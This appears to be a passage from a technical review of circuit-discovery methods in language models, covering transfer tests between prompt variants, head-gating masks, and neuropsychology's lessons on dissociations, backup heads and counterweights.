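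### Ranking units from paraphrases

Some of the inconsistency between circuits may come from the prompts. *Beyond Patching* introduces spectral circuit analysis, which ranks units without using corrupted prompts. The idea is that paraphrases of a prompt should engage the same mechanism, so what their gradients have in common should reflect the task rather than the wording.

The method uses 100 examples of a task, each with five paraphrases. For every paraphrase, it calculates how the loss would change with each of the model's weights, then averages the results over the five. It next uses singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for 95% of the variation in the 100 averaged gradients. It does this separately for the heads and for the MLP weights of each layer. A unit's score is

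$$I(u) = \text{consistency} \times \text{share}$$

where the share measures how much the unit contributes to those directions, adjusted for its number of weights. To calculate the consistency of a layer's heads or MLP weights, the method scales each gradient to length 1, averages them, and takes the length of the average. Two gradients that point the same way give 1, two at right angles give 0.71, and two that point in opposite directions give 0.

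On the sentences about John and Mary in GPT-2 small, nine or ten of the ten highest-ranked heads belonged to the 26-head circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand. Over the whole ranking, spectral analysis had an average precision of 0.69, compared with 0.86–0.89 for the EAP methods. It was weakest at finding heads that detect repeated words. Average precision changed little with the number of paraphrases, staying between 0.65 and 0.68 for 2 to 15 per example.

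The method usually still involves a contrast, because its loss compares the right answer with a wrong one. It also produces one ranking per task, so it can't show whether individual examples use the same units, which Li and Subramani measured with reuse.

It also compares tasks as part of the search, which is more relevant here. It labels a unit universal, shared by a family of tasks, or specific to one task, depending on the unit's importance and on how closely its gradient directions agree between tasks. To test the labels, the researchers restricted the residual stream to the directions associated with a set of units and measured how much the right answer's lead changed. In GPT-2 small, nine universal heads in the first three layers raised the lead on all 12 tasks. Six heads labelled specific to the John-and-Mary task raised it by 0.67 logits on that task and lowered it on the other 11.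 A single head raised it by 0.59 and 0.82 logits on two tasks about countries and had almost no effect on most others.

These results suggest that a head can be specific when a method selects for specificity. But the test shows only that a head carries useful information, not that the model needs it. The labels also depend on thresholds. Raising or lowering the threshold for universal units by 20% changed the labels of 16 or 36 of the 168 units. In Pythia-160M, the universal units had no clear effect on most tasks, and the units labelled specific to the John-and-Mary task didn't help with it.

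### What this means for head gating

The near-zero gap for heads and MLP blocks doesn't directly apply to contrastive head gating. Nam and colleagues' method never closes an MLP block, so it can't break a task by removing the backbone. Also, EAP-IG selects units that matter a lot to a task, whether or not they matter to other tasks, while the contrastive objective is meant to find heads that matter more to one variant than to the other.

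Heads can still be general. In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found three heads that were in the circuits for all six tasks. One mostly attended to the start of the text, as heads often do when there is nothing to retrieve. Another put 34% of its attention on the digits in addition problems and 47% on the names in sentences like the one about John and Mary. A head like this might matter more with ten examples than with an instruction, just because there is more to retrieve. A mask would then turn it off, although it has no particular role in inferring rules.

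The contrastive objective preserves performance only on the retained variant, so a mask that makes the model fail on the ten-example prompts but not on the instructions could also ruin its performance on addition or ordinary text.

To measure a specificity gap for these masks, a researcher could train several on different contrasts. One mask might break prompts with examples but keep instructions, another might break answers in French but keep those in English, and a third might break calculation but keep writing out. The researcher would then test every mask on each variant that any of them was trained to break. If the French mask damaged performance on antonym prompts with ten examples as much as the first mask did, there would be little reason to call the heads the first mask turns off a sub-circuit for inferring rules.

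## When two variants give two subgraphs: separate mechanisms or noise

Suppose a researcher finds one circuit for antonym prompts with ten examples and another for antonym prompts with an instruction, and the two circuits share only half their edges. The model may use different mechanisms for the two kinds of prompt, or the search may have picked different edges by chance. If it was chance, a second search on the same prompts would give a circuit that differs just as much.

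Two studies from 2026 seem to support different explanations. Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits that looked different but did the same job, while Rai and colleagues found that circuits for different versions of a task often fail on each other's prompts.

### Changing only how common the words are

Bayat Makou and colleagues varied word frequency, which shouldn't change the mechanism. Each prompt has five random words, a sixth word, ten other words, and then the first five again, so the model should continue with the sixth. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt come from a single frequency band, and a fifth condition mixes the four bands. A typical word occurs about twice per million tokens of the training data in the lowest band and about 100 times in the highest. The researchers matched the bands for word length.

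Researchers ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They ran the search three times for each condition, with new prompts each time, which gave 75 circuits in total. The repeats show how much two circuits differ when nothing relevant has changed.

In the largest model, circuits from the same band had an average Jaccard index of 0.385, and circuits from different bands averaged 0.366. The band therefore affected which edges ACDC kept, but only slightly. The gap was between 0.013 and 0.032 in all five models. A researcher who ran one search per band would have seen only the 0.366 overlap between bands and might have concluded that the model handles rare and common words differently.

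Redundancy can explain why repeated searches disagree, as it can with head gating. If two edges are interchangeable, a slight change in the prompts can determine which one ACDC keeps. In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three circuits for the same band, but circuits were about as accurate on the prompts from another repeat as on their own.

Working subgraphs can differ even more when researchers search for different ones. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, trained a mask over GPT-2's edges for the sentences about John and Mary, then trained another with a penalty for reusing the same edges. The resulting subgraphs had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96. With all other edges set to zero, each subgraph preferred the right name every time. The researchers conclude that several such mechanisms coexist in the normal model. However, removing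 the smaller subgraph from the full model reduced accuracy to 46%, about chance for two names, even though 93% of the larger subgraph's edges remained. Either the 96 shared edges are crucial, or the larger subgraph works only when most of the model is switched off.

### Transfer efficiency

Different edges might still do different things, so Bayat Makou and colleagues tested what they contribute. They started from a core of edges that appear in the circuits for all five conditions. They then added further edges from the circuit for band $b$ and measured the gain in accuracy on each condition. Transfer efficiency is

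$$\text{TE}(b) = \frac{\text{average gain on the other four conditions}}{\text{gain on band } b}$$

An efficiency of 100% means the added edges help every condition equally, and 0% means they help only their own band. In the largest model, the core alone answered about 12% of prompts correctly. The added edges raised accuracy by an average of 75.6 percentage points on their own band and 73.3 points on the other conditions, an efficiency of 73.3 / 75.6 = 97%. The lowest efficiency was 81%, in the smallest model. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1–3 points.

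The paper defines the edges added in this test as those found in only one condition, but in every model, adding them closes the entire gap between the core and the full circuit on their own band. The paper also reports that edges found in only one condition contribute almost nothing. The researchers therefore probably added all of the circuit's edges outside the core, including many that several conditions share. If so, the high efficiency shows that whole circuits work almost equally well on every band, but it is little evidence about the edges found in only one condition.

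Two other results indicate that most of the apparently specialised edges were artefacts of a particular search. In the four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover 99% of the gap between the core and the full circuit. Only 1–2% of the edges specific to one condition appeared in all three repeats, compared with 57–82% of the core edges.

In all five models, circuits kept a small advantage of 1.6–2.9 percentage points on their own band. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to resample ablation because it disappeared under zero ablation. But zero ablation damaged the three largest models so badly that the added edges raised accuracy by less than half a point on any band, which left almost no gains to compare. With mean ablation, the advantage reached about 7 points in two models, though it varied too much to be statistically significant.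 A weak form of specialisation therefore remains possible. The main test could also miss small effects, since it had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage only if the true advantage was at least 1.3–2.6 points, depending on the model.

### Keeping edges or keeping whole units

These results depend on evaluating circuits at the level of edges. Suppose a circuit includes the edge from head A to head B, and head A also sends its output to 100 other units. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edge from A to B and replaces the signal on the other 100 with corrupted values. Source-level evaluation keeps all 101 because head A is the source of at least one selected edge.

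Source-level evaluation can therefore make an incomplete circuit look almost sufficient by itself, hiding how much the model depends on edges outside it. In the largest model, the core's accuracy was about 12% at the edge level but about 97% at the source level, a difference of 85 points. In the smallest model, the difference was 22 points.

Contrastive head gating opens or closes a head's entire output, so it can't isolate one of the head's connections. If the model used the same heads for both antonym prompts but connected them differently, a mask over heads could miss the difference.

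### Swapping activations and changing the task

Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped the residual stream at the final token between prompts from different bands. If the bands use compatible representations, the model should give the answer to the prompt that supplied the activations. The four larger models did so at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands. Success rates for swaps within a band and between bands differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

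This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the researchers report the layer where swapping worked best, which was always late in the network. In two of the four models it was the last layer, where the residual stream should already contain the answer. Swapping the answer would work even if the model had used completely different mechanisms to find it.

One real difference between the bands was that the model's prediction settled in later layers for rare words than for common ones, and this delay was largest in the biggest model. The same circuit can evidently take more layers to reach a stable answer on some inputs than on others.

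The researchers repeated the main tests on another task, subject–verb agreement. The model had to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The curtains near the scaffold", again with nouns from different frequency bands. Transfer efficiency was 94–99% across the three bands with matched word lengths. Only one of the five models showed a significant advantage (1.9 points) for a circuit's own band.

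The antonym prompts differ greatly in length, and a smaller test on the copying task shows how length can affect a circuit. The researchers shortened the copying prompts by removing the ten words between the two copies of the sequence. In Pythia-160M, the circuits for the short and long prompts had a Jaccard index of 0.54. But the long-prompt circuit scored 92% on long prompts and 89% on short ones, while the short-prompt circuit scored 83% on short prompts and 80% on long ones. A change in length can thus alter a circuit's edges without much effect on what the circuit can do.

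### Could the tests detect two mechanisms?

To check whether the tests always produced high transfer, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined which rule applied. Under the first rule, the model had to find an earlier copy of the last token and repeat whatever followed it. Under the second, it had to ignore the rest of the context and give the last token's partner from a memorised table. The prompts could be identical except for the cue.

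Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating attention heads after the first layer broke the copying rule but not the memorised one, and ablating MLP blocks did the reverse. This confirmed, before the researchers ran ACDC, that the rules used different units.

| Comparison | Jaccard index | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Same copying task, same word frequency (Pythia-1.4B) | 0.385 | Almost complete |
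| Same copying task, different word frequency (Pythia-1.4B) | 0.366 | 97% efficiency |
| Same rule, repeated search (small models) | 0.789 | Almost complete |
| Different rules (small models) | 0.211 | −6% efficiency |

When the rules differed, the added edges slightly reduced accuracy on the other rule. The tests can therefore detect a real difference, at least when the mechanisms are almost entirely separate. They may be less sensitive when variants share most of their computation and differ in one sub-task, as the antonym prompts might. The researchers also didn't extract any circuits from prompts with worked examples.

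### Versions of a task that don't transfer

Rai and colleagues made larger changes to their prompts. They wrote 32 versions of four tasks: completing the sentence about John and Mary, recalling which object is in which box, addition, and continuing a repeated sequence. Some versions add names or boxes, some change the word order, and some replace names with labels such as "Person X". For each version, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit with 5% of the model's edges. They tested GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the tasks each model could do reasonably well.

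They then ran each circuit on the prompts for other versions of its task. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit scored worse than the target version's own circuit by more than they would expect from the choice of test questions. The counts below combine the three models.

| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | 3 | 14 | 4 |
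| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some of the failures are large. When Qwen was given eight boxes, the circuit for questions about the first box had a faithfulness of 0.27 on questions about the eighth, while the eighth box's own circuit scored 0.93. The first box's circuit still scored 0.68 on questions about the seventh box, so most of the drop came at the end of the list. The model may process the last box differently because it comes just before the question.

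The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for different mechanisms. They include the change from names to letters in all three models. In GPT-2, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on letters, while the letters' own circuit scored 0.83. The circuit for letters scored 0.60 on names, while the names' own circuit scored 0.73. But some of the other failures were marginal. In Qwen, the eighth box's circuit scored 0.92 on questions about the fourth box, which counted as a failure because the fourth box's own circuit scored 0.98.

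A more serious weakness is that the allowance for noise covers only the choice of test questions. The researchers didn't repeat the search to see how much two circuits for the same version differ in performance. They found that circuits from separate halves of one version's data had a Jaccard index of 0.58, compared with 0.30–0.48 for the seven pairs. Noise therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole difference in edges, but the comparison doesn't show whether it could explain the smaller failures of transfer.

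Low overlap also didn't reliably predict failure. In Llama, the circuits for adding two numbers and for adding three had a Jaccard index of only 0.36 but worked equally well on each other's problems. Across all tasks, the median index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for those that transferred one way.

### When one circuit contains two mechanisms

A search can also hide a real difference by combining two mechanisms in one circuit. In the mixture of addition and box questions from the first section, for example, one circuit was faithful to both tasks, although neither task's own circuit worked on the other task.

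Rai and colleagues checked where the mixed circuit's edges came from. About 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit, and 2% in neither. So the search had mostly combined edges from the two separate circuits rather than finding a new mechanism that handles both tasks.

A minority of the prompts in a mixture can bring a second mechanism into a circuit. In GPT-2, when sentences about John and Mary made up 30% of the data and repeated sequences made up the rest, the resulting circuit was 88% as faithful on the sentences as the circuit for those sentences alone. This doesn't always happen. With plain EAP instead of EAP-IG, the mixed circuit for addition and boxes scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on the boxes.

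Mixed circuits make transfer tests harder to interpret. If both variants' prompts involve the same two mechanisms, their circuits may transfer perfectly in both directions. If only one variant's prompts involve both mechanisms, transfer may work in only one direction. Neither result would show how many mechanisms each circuit contains.

### Grouping the prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues try to avoid mixed circuits by sorting the prompts before the search. For each prompt, they score every edge with EAP-IG and keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score. They compress each set into 20 numbers, cluster the prompts with a standard algorithm, and find a separate circuit for each cluster.

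The method worked well on mixtures of different tasks. In all three models, every group contained prompts from only one task. The method also mostly separated the versions in the seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction.

Separating the prompts is easier than showing that they use different mechanisms. The method perfectly separated additions of two numbers from additions of three in Llama, even though their circuits had transferred in both directions. Only four of the seven pairs gave circuits that clearly divided the prompts between them, and a fifth showed a weaker division. Random groups also showed a division for two of the pairs. For pairs that had transferred in one or both directions, the method wasn't consistently better than random grouping.

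The researchers also had to supply the correct number of groups when they mixed versions of one task. Their automatic rule typically produced ten groups where there were only two or three versions. The method is still useful for suggesting which prompts to compare, but a researcher who doesn't already know how many mechanisms to expect can't rely on the number of groups it finds.

### How both studies can be right

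The studies agree on the task they share. The repeated sequences that Rai and colleagues used require much the same copying as Bayat Makou and colleagues' prompts, and all nine pairs of these versions transferred in both directions. The failures came from other tasks, where the changes plausibly required the model to do something different. For example, choosing among three names may take an extra step, whereas copying a rare word follows the same rule as copying a common one.

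The search methods also differed. The order of removal matters less with EAP-IG than with ACDC, but Rai and colleagues ran EAP-IG only once per version, so they can't tell how much of a shortfall another run would produce. Bayat Makou and colleagues had repeat runs, so they can compare every difference between bands with the difference between repeats.

Their measures of success also differ in strictness. Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly counted correct answers, while Rai and colleagues measured the right answer's lead over the alternatives. If a transferred circuit reduces that lead from 4 logits to 2 and the empty circuit gives no lead, faithfulness falls from 1 to 0.5, but accuracy doesn't change because the answer is still right. Some of the failures in the second study might therefore have counted as successes in the first.

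### Comparing two variants in practice

Together, the studies suggest first finding several circuits for each type of antonym prompt, using new words and examples each time. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three repeats, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the edges that appear in most of them.

The next step is to compare the overlap within each prompt type with the overlap between them. Suppose two demonstration circuits have a Jaccard index of 0.40. If a demonstration circuit and an instruction circuit have an index of 0.38, the difference in edges is no reason to suspect separate mechanisms. An index of 0.15 would give more reason to suspect them. These comparisons should use one model at a time, because the average overlap between circuits for the same band ranged from 0.385 to 0.795 across the Pythia models.

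Transfer tests should then run in both directions, with the repeated circuits' scores as the baseline. Suppose a demonstration circuit has a faithfulness of 0.70 on instruction prompts. If the repeated instruction circuits score between 0.68 and 0.92 on new instruction prompts, 0.70 is within their normal range. If they all score between 0.88 and 0.92, the shortfall is probably real.

| Overlap between variants | Transfer | Most plausible reading |
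|---|---|---|
| Similar to overlap within a variant | Both ways | Noise in the search |
| Clearly lower | Both ways | Different edges that can do the same job |
| Clearly lower | One way | A nested mechanism, partly different mechanisms or a difference in circuit size |
| Clearly lower | Neither way | Mechanisms that differ at least in part |

Transfer in only one direction is the hardest result to interpret. In Llama, the circuit for sentences with three names scored 0.98 on sentences with two, but the circuit for two names scored only 0.57 on sentences with three. This could mean the model uses the same mechanisms for both kinds of sentence, plus an extra one for three names. That would be ideal for a contrastive method, because the additional edges would be candidates for the extra sub-task.

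But a larger circuit can produce the same pattern just because it is more likely to include whatever another variant needs. In the largest Pythia model, circuits from the two lower frequency bands had about 21% more edges than those from the two higher bands. The larger circuits scored 92% on prompts with more common words, while the smaller ones scored 72% on prompts with rarer words. On the agreement task, the low-frequency circuits weren't consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. That makes circuit size a better explanation than a special mechanism for rare words.

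Fixing the number of edges, as Rai and colleagues did, removes this advantage but doesn't settle the question, because an easy variant's circuit may then have spare edges that help with other prompts. It is better to repeat the transfer test at several sizes. If the demonstration circuit works on instructions only when it is larger than the instruction circuit, its success may be due to size. If it still works at the same size or smaller, and the instruction circuit fails on demonstrations even when enlarged, a nested mechanism becomes more likely.

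Even if each circuit fails on the other's prompt type, the two could still share edges for producing the antonym and differ in how they identify the task. Suppose the shared edges alone score 10% on each prompt type, and adding the rest of the demonstration circuit raises accuracy by 70 points on demonstrations but only 7 on instructions. The added edges then have a transfer efficiency of 10%, which makes them good candidates for a sub-circuit that serves the demonstrations, provided that repeated searches keep finding them.

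## What a dissociation does and does not show

Suppose repeated searches and transfer tests all show that disabling certain heads makes a model fail to produce antonyms when the prompt gives ten examples, but not when it gives an instruction. These heads may infer the rule from the examples, but the result doesn't prove that they do. Neuroscientists and psychologists have long drawn this kind of conclusion from brain scans and brain damage, and they have found several ways the reasoning can go wrong.

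### Pure insertion

Many early brain-imaging studies added a process to a task and subtracted the activity during the simpler task from the activity during the harder one. Friston and Price, in *Modules and brain mapping*, recall that their "first misconception" was to attribute whatever remained to the added process. That attribution is valid only under pure insertion, the assumption that adding a process to a task neither changes the existing processes nor triggers new ones.

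Friston and colleagues rejected this assumption in *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996). Their experiment varied both whether people recognised an object and whether they retrieved a name. Retrieving a name did not by itself activate the inferotemporal region, but it strongly changed how that region responded to objects. A simple subtraction could therefore have suggested that the region is involved in retrieving names or that it isn't, depending on whether the two tasks involved objects.

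Comparing the two antonym prompts relies on a similar assumption, that the model produces the antonym the same way whether it gets the rule from examples or from an instruction. To address such assumptions, Friston and colleagues proposed a factorial design, which varies two factors independently and measures every combination. For the antonym task, the second factor could be the operation. The invented numbers below show how much the correct answer's lead shrinks, in logits, when a researcher closes one head.

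| Operation | Ten examples | Instruction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the antonym | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Repeat the word | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Simple subtraction uses only the first row, where the difference of 1.6 suggests that the head infers rules from examples. A head that infers rules in general should have a difference of about 1.6 in the second row too, because the model also has to infer a rule from those examples ("hot → hot, big → big"). But there the head matters no more after examples than after an instruction, so the interaction, which is the difference between the two differences, is 1.6. The head therefore does something that matters only when examples and antonyms occur together, such as finding an earlier pair whose meaning is close to the new word's.

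Repeating a word may be so easy that it needs little inference, so it would be better to include plurals and translations as well. Nam and colleagues test masks on a task absent from training, which gives some of the same protection because closing a head that matters only to antonyms wouldn't break plurals.

Interactions also depend on the scale used to measure the effect. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and closing a head lowers the right one's lead by 2 logits on both variants. If the lead falls from 4 to 2 on one variant and from 1 to −1 on the other, the probability of the right answer falls from 98% to 88% on the first and from 73% to 27% on the second. There is no interaction in logits but a large one in probabilities, and accuracy would be just as misleading. Researchers should therefore be wary of an interaction that disappears when they change the metric.

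### Double dissociations without modules

Psychologists call it a single dissociation when damage impairs one task and spares another. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) illustrates its main weakness with a damaged knee. A person with a bad knee may be able to walk but not run, although both depend on the knee. Similarly, a mask may break one variant of a task just because that variant is more demanding.

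A double dissociation adds a second case with the opposite pattern. For example, one patient read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while another read 67% of concrete words but 13% of abstract ones. Many researchers took such pairs as evidence that the mind has separate modules for the two tasks. Nam and colleagues' masks form a similar pair when one preserves the model's ability to use demonstrations but breaks its ability to follow instructions, and the other does the reverse.

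In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) produced both reading deficits in a single artificial neural network that had no separate components for concrete and abstract words. Bullinaria explains in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* that the network converted spelling into meaning and then into pronunciation, with a "clean-up" layer that corrected imprecise meanings. Concrete words had more features of meaning and relied more on the clean-up layer, while abstract words relied more on the direct connections from spelling. Damage to the clean-up connections therefore mostly harmed concrete words, and damage to the spelling connections mostly harmed abstract words. Malharin and colleagues add that random damage to either set of connections could produce either deficit, depending on which connections Plaut removed.

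They found something similar in a simpler network. They trained ten versions of it, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections from spelling to meaning. Most copies then did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. This is a weak standard for a double dissociation, because even a small difference in each direction would meet it.

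Bullinaria doubts that such results tell us much about large networks. In small networks, each unit can matter so much that random damage produces arbitrary deficits, and he found that apparent double dissociations turned into single ones as he added units. Plaut's hidden and clean-up layers had only ten units each. Bullinaria also argues that the two places Plaut damaged contribute differently to the two kinds of word. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what to call a module.

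The problem with small networks could also affect attention heads, because there are few of them and some are important. Trained masks also differ from random damage. There are more than $10^{200}$ ways to open or close the 672 heads of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and training searches among them for one that harms the two variants as unequally as possible. A double dissociation is less surprising after such a search than after random damage, so it is weaker evidence of separate modules. The evidence is stronger if the mask also succeeds on held-out tasks.

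Bullinaria describes another kind of misleading double dissociation, called a resource artefact. Two tasks may depend on the same resource in different ways, so that mild damage impairs the first task more and severe damage impairs the second more. A patient with mild damage will then do better on the second task than on the first, and a patient with severe damage will show the reverse, but the patient with mild damage will do better than the other patient on both tasks.

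Nam and colleagues' results on plurals don't fit this pattern. Each mask did less harm than the other to the format it was meant to keep, so the amount of damage to a single shared resource can't explain both results.

Chater argues that double dissociations can't serve as a general rule for discovering modules, but that even a single dissociation can be informative if a whole class of models can't reproduce it. The results on plurals rule out the idea that every head matters equally to both formats, but they are consistent with a large shared mechanism in which a few heads matter more to one format than to the other.

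### Backups and counterweights

Dissociations are even harder to interpret when a system has more than one way to do a task. Friston and Price describe patients who could still read after damage to only one of two brain pathways, while a patient with damage to both was impaired. Studying only patients with one damaged pathway would have suggested that neither matters for reading. As with the factorial design above, one needs all four combinations: no damage, each kind of damage alone, and both together.

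Language models have similar redundancy. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when one attention layer was ablated, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and might be expected to encourage backups.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about John and Mary. Three heads are largely responsible for writing the right name to the output. Removing all three lowered the right name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, because the combined direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backups at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57. Removing the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual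 effects.

To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure each head's ablation effect twice and rank heads by the increase:

$$\text{growth}(u \mid S) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ after removing } S) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ in the intact model})$$

Here $S$ is the set of heads the researcher has already identified, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the model's output when one also removes head $u$. Removing an irrelevant head has a small effect whether or not $S$ has been removed, while removing a backup head has a small effect when $S$ is intact and a large one after $S$ is removed.

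The ranking placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best attribution score based on the intact model alone. But the method may be much less reliable elsewhere. In twelve further tests on four kinds of head, the rank correlation between growth and how much of the repair each head carried averaged only 0.12.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether backups switch on at all. They propose that some units constantly push against a signal from earlier in the network. When ablation removes the signal, the push against it disappears too, which looks like compensation. They write a unit's contribution to the right answer as

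$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the earlier signal. It is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone, and −1 when the signal comes from a prompt with the opposite answer. A unit with a negative $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight. If $\text{own}_r$ is 0.2 and $\gamma_r$ is −0.5, the unit contributes −0.3 in the intact model and 0.2 after ablation. It seems to have come to the rescue, although the rule it follows hasn't changed.

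They tested this in four models that judged statements as true or false. Of 81 units that the earlier signal could reach, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths fairly well. For the sentences about John and Mary, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

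This is good evidence that some apparent repair is a constant response to a changing input. It is less clear that all repair works this way, because the main experiment covers one task and only units whose outputs promote or suppress words related to truth or falsity. Gong and colleagues' results could fit either account, since their backups already contributed a little in the intact model and contributed more as the researchers removed more of the three main heads. In both accounts, removing one head changes what others contribute, so the resulting damage can differ greatly from what the head contributed before.

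### Alternatives and units needed together

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues try to sort the connections in a circuit by how they combine. Some units need all of their inputs (an AND gate), some need only one (an OR gate), and some add up the effects of each (an ADDER gate). Noising tends to miss inputs that can substitute for one another, and denoising tends to miss inputs that are needed together.

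The researchers therefore run a search in both directions and compare the results:

| Found by noising | Found by denoising | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | AND: needed together |
| No | Yes | OR: alternatives |
| Yes | Yes | ADDER: separate contributions |

A test of the AND, OR and ADDER labels in GPT-2 small removed one or two edges into the same unit. For AND gates, removing one edge did about as much damage as removing two. For OR gates, removing one did little damage. For ADDER gates, removing two did clearly more damage than removing one. The roles of the connected heads also fit the labels, since OR gates mostly joined heads with the same known function and AND gates usually joined heads with different functions.

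The two searches have to return about the same number of edges. If the noising search keeps many more, some ADDER edges will appear only in its results and look like AND edges. The scheme also can't identify other relationships, such as a unit that responds only when exactly one of two inputs is present.

Contrastive head gating closes heads in a working model, so it resembles noising. Redundancy causes more trouble on the retained variant than on the forgotten one, because a mask can close a head that the model normally uses for the retained variant if an alternative remains.

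### A shared head that looks specific

This can make a shared head look specific to one variant. Suppose one head helps to produce the antonym after both kinds of prompt. A backup can take over after an instruction, perhaps because it relies on the word "opposite", which doesn't appear in the ten examples. The accuracies might be:

| Heads closed | Ten examples | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% |
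| Shared head | 10% | 90% |
| Backup | 95% | 93% |
| Both | 10% | 8% |

A contrastive mask would close the shared head, because closing it breaks the ten-example variant and barely affects the other. A researcher might then conclude that the head infers the rule from examples, although it produces the answer in both variants. The other variant is barely affected because it alone has a backup for the head, which the mask leaves open.

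The last row reveals the mistake. With the backup already closed, closing the shared head lowers accuracy after an instruction from 93% to 8%. More prompts of the same two kinds or a different random seed wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the dissociation is real. Gong and colleagues' method could find the backup, because closing the backup lowers accuracy after an instruction by 2 points when the shared head is open and by 82 points when the shared head is closed.

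Another test measures what the shared head writes in the intact model. If the head raises the score of "slow" after both prompts, it evidently does more than read the examples. Researchers should therefore look for backups on the retained variant, even though it still works, before they call a closed head specific.

### Masks that create a behaviour

A mask can also make a model do something it wouldn't otherwise do. *Heads up! Large Language Models Can Perform Tasks Without Your Instruction* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that keeping some attention heads and masking others could make language models perform particular tasks without an instruction. *AHAMask* (2025) applies the same idea to language models that process audio. It trains a mask on examples of a task without instructions, so only the mask can specify the task.

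Han and colleagues conclude that models contain "functional pathways", groups of heads that are crucial for specific tasks. That may be true, but a simpler reading is that the mask creates a preference for antonyms out of parts that normally produce something else. Suppose that on a prompt containing only the word "fast", one head adds 1 logit to "slow" and another adds 4 to "fast", so the model repeats the word. Masking the second head makes the model answer "slow", although the first head didn't determine the intact model's answer.

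A mask can even make a network with random, untrained weights classify images, if it can choose among enough individual connections. Head masks are far more limited. If every gate is either open or closed, a mask over 672 heads can hold only 672 bits, enough to specify about 40 tokens from Llama 3's vocabulary. It couldn't store a long list of antonyms, so the knowledge of antonyms must come from the model's weights. But the mask could easily be what makes the model use that knowledge.

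In the retained variant, a mask trained only on antonyms might keep the instruction prompt working by pushing the model towards antonyms regardless of the instruction. Training on several tasks at once, as Nam and colleagues did, largely avoids this problem, although a mask could still push the model towards something the tasks share, such as short answers.

One can test whether the mask preserves the model's ability to follow an instruction by running the masked model with no instruction or examples, and then with an instruction for a different task. If the model still gives antonyms when asked for a plural, the mask itself is causing it to produce them.

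### Breaking the format instead of the rule

The forgotten variant has a similar problem, because a model can fail a task without losing the relevant ability. This may have happened in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026). Removing a single head from the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 60.4% to 23.7%, but lowered accuracy on a set of mathematics problems only from 65.7% to 64.4%. The model may have kept the knowledge that MMLU tests, even though these results suggest that the head stores or retrieves it.

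But accuracy on three other multiple-choice tests of knowledge also fell to between 23% and 26%, about chance for four options. On ARC-Challenge, which also tests science knowledge, accuracy rose slightly, from 46.4% to 46.8%. Researchers often score ARC-Challenge by comparing the probabilities of the full answers, but usually score MMLU by the letter the model chooses. If the tests were scored that way here, the most plausible explanation is that the model needs the head to connect an answer to its letter, and the facts may still be in the model.

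The forgetting objective depends only on the probability of the right answer, so it rewards this kind of damage as much as the loss of a rule.

A researcher could separate the two kinds of failure by ignoring the model's top answer and comparing the scores of a fixed list of words, such as "slow", "quick", "green" and "tall". If "slow" still scores highest after ten examples, the model has probably inferred the rule but failed to express it. The researcher could also change the layout to "hot → cold", where the model should still fail if the mask removes the ability to infer rules, but not if it disrupts only the "Q, A" format.

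### Many circuits, many interpretations

Even if a circuit passes such tests, other explanations may pass them too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example has two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1.

A network can compute XOR in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. It could also check whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse. The researchers looked for explanations in two ways.

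The first approach was to search for subgraphs that computed XOR perfectly by themselves, which turned up 85. Interpreting each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate gave an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. The second approach was to start from two possible algorithms and look for neurons that could carry the intermediate steps. Each match was tested by swapping activations between inputs and checking that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. This gave 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

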